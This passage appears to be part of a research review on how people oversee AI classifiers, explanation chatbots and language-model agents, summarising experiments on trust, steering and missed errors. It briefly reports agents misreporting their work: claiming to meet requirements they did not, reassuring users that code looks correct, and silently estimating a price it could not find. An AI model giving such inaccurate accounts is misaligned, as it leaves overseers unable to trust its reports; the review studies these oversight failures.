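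Each person used three versions of the system. In the first, they looked at a picture of a bird and asked for a suggestion. In the second, they described at least three features of the bird, such as the colour of its wings, before asking. In the third, the system also proposed which features to describe. The system appeared to use the descriptions, but the researchers had fixed its suggestions in advance, and 63% were right in every version.

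People accepted 34% of the suggestions when they only asked for them, 50% when they described the bird, and 48% when the system guided their descriptions. But they were no better at choosing which to accept:

| | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Described the bird | 51% | 49% |
| Described the bird with guidance | 47% | 50% |

The increase in accepted errors was significant with guidance (p = 0.038) and narrowly missed significance without it (p = 0.056). Describing the bird gave participants no better reason to accept a suggestion. Accepting more suggestions may still have been reasonable, because someone who can't recognise the birds and accepts everything will be right 63% of the time.

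Describing the birds also made people feel more strongly that they and the system were working as a team. The average rating rose from 2.4 out of 5 to 3.2 without guidance and 3.7 with guidance. How much people said they trusted the system didn't differ significantly. Gomez and colleagues didn't ask them to estimate its accuracy, so greater use doesn't show that people thought the system was right more often.

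The results also suggest that adjusting forecasts differs from correcting faces in more than subjectivity. A wing's colour is as factual as a face's position, yet giving this information made people more willing to follow the system. The timing may have mattered, because people described every bird before they saw the suggestion and so did the same work whether the system was right or wrong. They also rarely knew enough to notice an error. An experimenter could test these explanations by repeating the task with familiar birds, having some people describe each bird beforehand and others correct the system's description afterwards.

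Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that future research could try giving users only the illusion of control, so that they are more willing to use a program but can't make its forecasts worse. This might work when the program is much better than its users, but it would also give them a false belief about how the program works. Suppose a film service has a violence slider that does nothing. A user turns it down, happens to get two comedies, and concludes that it works. She may be more satisfied, but she will wrongly expect turning it up to change her recommendations, and she may let her children choose from them without checking. If she discovers that the slider does nothing, she may react like employees whose managers ask for opinions and ignore them, and trust the service less than if it had never had a slider.

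## Steering image classifiers, chat explanations and language-model agents

In the experiment by Gomez and colleagues, people described birds to a system that ignored their descriptions. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) gave people a bird classifier that did respond to their input. Steering the classifier made almost no difference to how well people could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

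Newer systems let users give many more kinds of input, such as questioning a chatbot about its reasons, rewriting an agent's plan or sending back its code. Experiments with these systems mostly measure whether people catch errors and how confident they are. Few measure how often people think the system is right, so there is less evidence on perceived accuracy for these systems than for face detectors.

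### Telling a bird classifier where to look

For each new photograph, the classifier found the 50 most similar photographs in its training set. It divided the new photograph into 49 squares and matched them to the parts of those photographs that looked most alike, such as beak to beak, wherever they appeared. It then named a species and showed five photographs of that species, with the best-matching squares marked. In the static version, people saw only this. In the interactive version, they could also choose which squares the classifier should use, such as those containing the beak, and see whether its answer changed. In both versions, they then accepted or rejected its original answer.

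Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 of these decisions. The researchers chose the photographs so that about half of the original answers were wrong.

| Correct decisions | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Classifier originally right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Classifier originally wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.75), with a margin of error of five to six points. The true margin is probably wider, because the test seems to treat 70 sets of decisions as independent when they came from only 18 people. Still, people accepted about 40% of the wrong answers whether or not they could steer.

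The result of steering affected whether people accepted the classifier's original answer. When that answer was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the classifier kept it after steering and 75% if the classifier's answer changed. When the original answer was wrong, they accepted it 47% of the time if the classifier kept it and 35% to 38% if its answer changed. Seeing a change made people more suspicious of both right and wrong answers, so it didn't help them much in telling the two apart.

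The classifier may keep the same answer after steering only because it has no better candidate, yet the unchanged answer looks trustworthy. If none of the 50 photographs it retrieved shows the right species, no choice of squares will produce the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues also note that most of the birds were centred and clearly visible, so the classifier was usually using the right part of the image already. Steering might be more useful in cluttered scenes.

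### Questioning a model about loans

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people are better at judging a model when they can ask it for explanations. The 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a recommendation from a model that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second could also browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as which features mattered most or the smallest change to the application that would reverse the recommendation. The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation in conversation. One clicked on prepared questions, another clicked on questions adapted to the reasons participants had given for their first decision, and the third typed their own questions to an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.

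| | No explanation | Dashboard | Prepared questions | Adapted questions | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

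Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer when the model disagreed. The GPT-4 group gave up right answers significantly more often than the dashboard group, but not significantly more often than the groups who clicked on questions. These figures are rough because each person saw only three wrong recommendations.

The groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, partly because people with explanations also tended to accept more good advice. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, more often than the average person in any group, so relying on the model more was not in itself a mistake. But explanations are supposed to help people see which recommendations to reject, and these made that harder.

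People who used the clickable conversations and people who used the dashboard didn't differ significantly in their trust in the model or in how well they thought they understood it. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation gave people a better understanding of the model and more trust in it than the dashboard did. On an objective test of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations, even though it spent the longest on the study (62 minutes on average, against 34 for the dashboard group).

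However, that test compared the three features that mattered most to a person's decision with those that mattered most to the model, so someone who understood the model's reasons but disagreed with them would score badly. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their preregistered experiment, so its results are more exploratory than the rest.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. This would fit the kitchen study, where explanations raised students' confidence but not the accuracy of their predictions. Or the mere presence of an explanation may reassure people, even if they don't take in its content.

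Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found signs of this by accident. They asked people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with suggestions from a system that was right 73% of the time. The 283 people in the analysis spent less than five seconds on the system's explanation in 45% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer to show that they were reading. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

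The hidden instruction makes people look more careless than they were, because it came with the easiest case, in which everyone's first answer was right and the system agreed. People had little reason to read on, and they generally took about half as long when the system agreed with them.

When the system disagreed, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written explanations held their attention longest, but didn't help everyone tell good suggestions from bad ones. Among people with no experience of AI, those who got written explanations switched 77% of the time when the system was right and 73% when it was wrong. (The researchers didn't test these subgroup figures for significance.)

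### Editing an agent's plan

A language-model agent plans a task and carries it out using tools such as a web browser or a booking service. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, as it did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. One group could edit the agent's plan before it started, another could approve or change each action as it worked, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

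Three of the tasks show where involvement made a difference:

| Tasks completed correctly | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out the second transaction unless someone split the step in two. Only about one person in eight ended up with the right result, even among those who could edit the plan. The alarm plan was already correct, and editing it did more harm than good. The plan for Japan was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could fix that only if they supervised the agent's actions.

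So involving people helped when there was a fault they could both notice and act on. Across all six tasks, though, the four groups' results didn't differ significantly.

Trust didn't match performance any better when people were involved. In a study by He and colleagues, people said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Their trust counted as justified if they trusted a perfect plan or doubted an imperfect one. All four groups averaged 50% or 51%. Three of the six original plans were perfect, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%. People came close to doing this, scoring between 75% and 97% on tasks with perfect plans and between 3% and 27% on the others.

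This measure is too strict in places. The plan for paying a credit-card bill counted as imperfect, but an unsupervised agent still completed the task 78% of the time, so trusting that plan was reasonable. Trust in the finished work is a fairer test, and on that test people's judgements were right 64% to 66% of the time, again with no significant difference between groups. When nobody supervised the agent, it got the trip to Japan wrong 94% of the time, and more than half of the people in that group must have trusted an unsuitable itinerary.

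The researchers think the plans misled people because their clear structure and coverage of most of the task made them plausible. But people who could edit plans were less confident in them, and those who supervised actions were less confident in the results. They may have doubted their own changes, with good reason in the case of the alarms. Over-trust was common in every group, and taking part did not cause or eliminate it.

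### Checking work that looks finished

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely how people miss an agent's errors. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two more it had a visible fault and failed the automatic checks, and on the other two it had a silent fault but passed them. The researchers warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. People could edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

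They fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. On average, they were almost as confident in code with a silent fault as in code they had repaired.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more checking than was required, but in 23 of those this was only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. For example, one function was meant to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases people did produce evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

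A general check can therefore raise a person's confidence without testing the part that is wrong. Interaction gives users more chances to run such checks, and an agent that replies "everything looks correct" reassures them further.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone how their solutions had performed. The share of silent faults that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

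The experiment had no group that reviewed the code without interacting, so it can't show that interaction caused the overconfidence. People can also be overconfident when they only judge an AI system's work. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers assess AI-written statements of what a piece of code should do. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Explanations didn't help overall.

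Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, compared a plainer display with a more interactive one, but with only 12 people. Each person checked eight answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. For four answers, they had a log of the agent's actions, with screenshots. For the other four, they also had a list of the task's requirements, marked as met, unmet or unknown, and a list of the agent's assumptions. They could click an item to see the evidence for it.

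| | Log only | Log with linked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging from the published figures, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the lists, people worked faster but caught no more errors, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The difference in confidence is large but very uncertain, since its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The tick marks may have contributed to it, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, people saw a green tick beside that requirement.

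In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can visit the right website and still read the wrong price. In another of the team's studies, people could edit the agent's plan and take over its browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

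Some evidence also favours interaction. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people checked a model's reasoning faster and more accurately with three interactive formats than with ordinary text. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) let 16 people edit a model's reasoning, laid out as a hierarchy of topics, and found that participants could quickly spot and interrupt errors. Interaction may help most when it leads people to the step that is wrong, but these studies don't settle that because they differ in both their tasks and their displays.

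### When missed errors count as successes

Error salience applies only to the errors that people notice. They count the ones they miss as successes, which pushes their estimates up. The formula used earlier for the face detector can include both effects. If a person notices n of the 18 errors in 90 outputs, and weighs each of those w times as heavily as a success, then:

perceived accuracy = (90 − n) / (90 − n + nw)

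The table shows her estimates when the system's actual accuracy is 80%. (Like the earlier calculation, this is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the experiments.)

| Errors noticed | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 18 | 80% | 73% | 67% |
| 12 of 18 | 87% | 81% | 76% |
| 9 of 18 | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 6 of 18 | 93% | 90% | 88% |

A user who notices half of the errors or fewer overestimates the system's accuracy, even if she gives double weight to each error she notices. In the coding experiment, people noticed fewer than half of the silent faults.

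The effect of correcting the system then depends on whether it helps her find errors. Suppose she reads casually, notices six errors and gives them no extra weight, so she estimates the system's accuracy at 93%. If correcting the system makes her search harder, she might notice 12 errors and weigh each one and a half times as heavily. Her estimate would then fall to 81%, which is almost right. But if correcting the system only reassures her, she still notices six errors and estimates 93%, and she becomes more confident in that estimate.

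Researchers haven't tested how correcting or questioning a coding agent affects users' percentage estimates of its accuracy. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) is one of the few recent experiments to measure perceived accuracy. It varied how often a system refused to answer, but this didn't significantly change how accurate people thought its answers were (F(4,594) = 0.42). People rated genuine answers as more accurate than invented ones, but they never corrected or steered the system. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) asked people to correct faulty steps in a model's reasoning. The researchers measured how well people judged individual answers and how often their feedback led to a correct answer.

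People may also decline an invitation to correct. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political issues, and a language model wrote paragraphs to express them. When asked to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly very slightly. Many paragraphs may have needed no changes, but when people rarely edit, error salience has little chance to affect how accurate they think the system is.

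### How far the earlier experiments apply

Error salience may still matter when an agent's errors are obvious. A failed code check, like a missing box around a face, is hard for the user to overlook and takes time to fix. Someone whose coding agent often fails visibly could come to underestimate it, but overestimate its work on tasks where faults are hard to notice. A single question about overall accuracy would combine these two misjudgments.

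The face detector was right 80% of the time whatever people did, but an agent's accuracy varies by task. In the planning experiment, an unsupervised agent booked flights correctly 98% of the time and planned the trip to Japan correctly 6% of the time. Users' edits also affect the results, so they may be unsure whether the agent or they themselves caused an error. To measure how accurate users think an agent is, researchers would have to specify which tasks they mean, and whether they mean the agent's first attempt or the finished work.

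Some experiments with agents also used unrealistic error rates. In the coding experiment, the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of six tasks, probably far more often than a current agent would be on such short functions. Users of better agents have fewer errors to correct, but also less reason to look for them. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who checked a system's work at first, then stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

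The new experiments, like the old ones, are limited by their short sessions. People use a coding agent for months, and their habits may change in ways that can't be seen in an hour in a laboratory. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites evidence that as reviewers see more code changes written by agents, they approve more of them and comment less. The reviewers might be growing careless, or they might be learning which changes are safe to approve.

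Participants in the face experiments had nothing to lose if the detector was wrong. This is mostly true of the agent experiments too, although the planning experiment paid a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. One programmer in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the consequences were serious. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people miss through lack of effort, but this is less likely for what they miss through lack of knowledge. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, and a beginner with more at stake would still have to know what to test.
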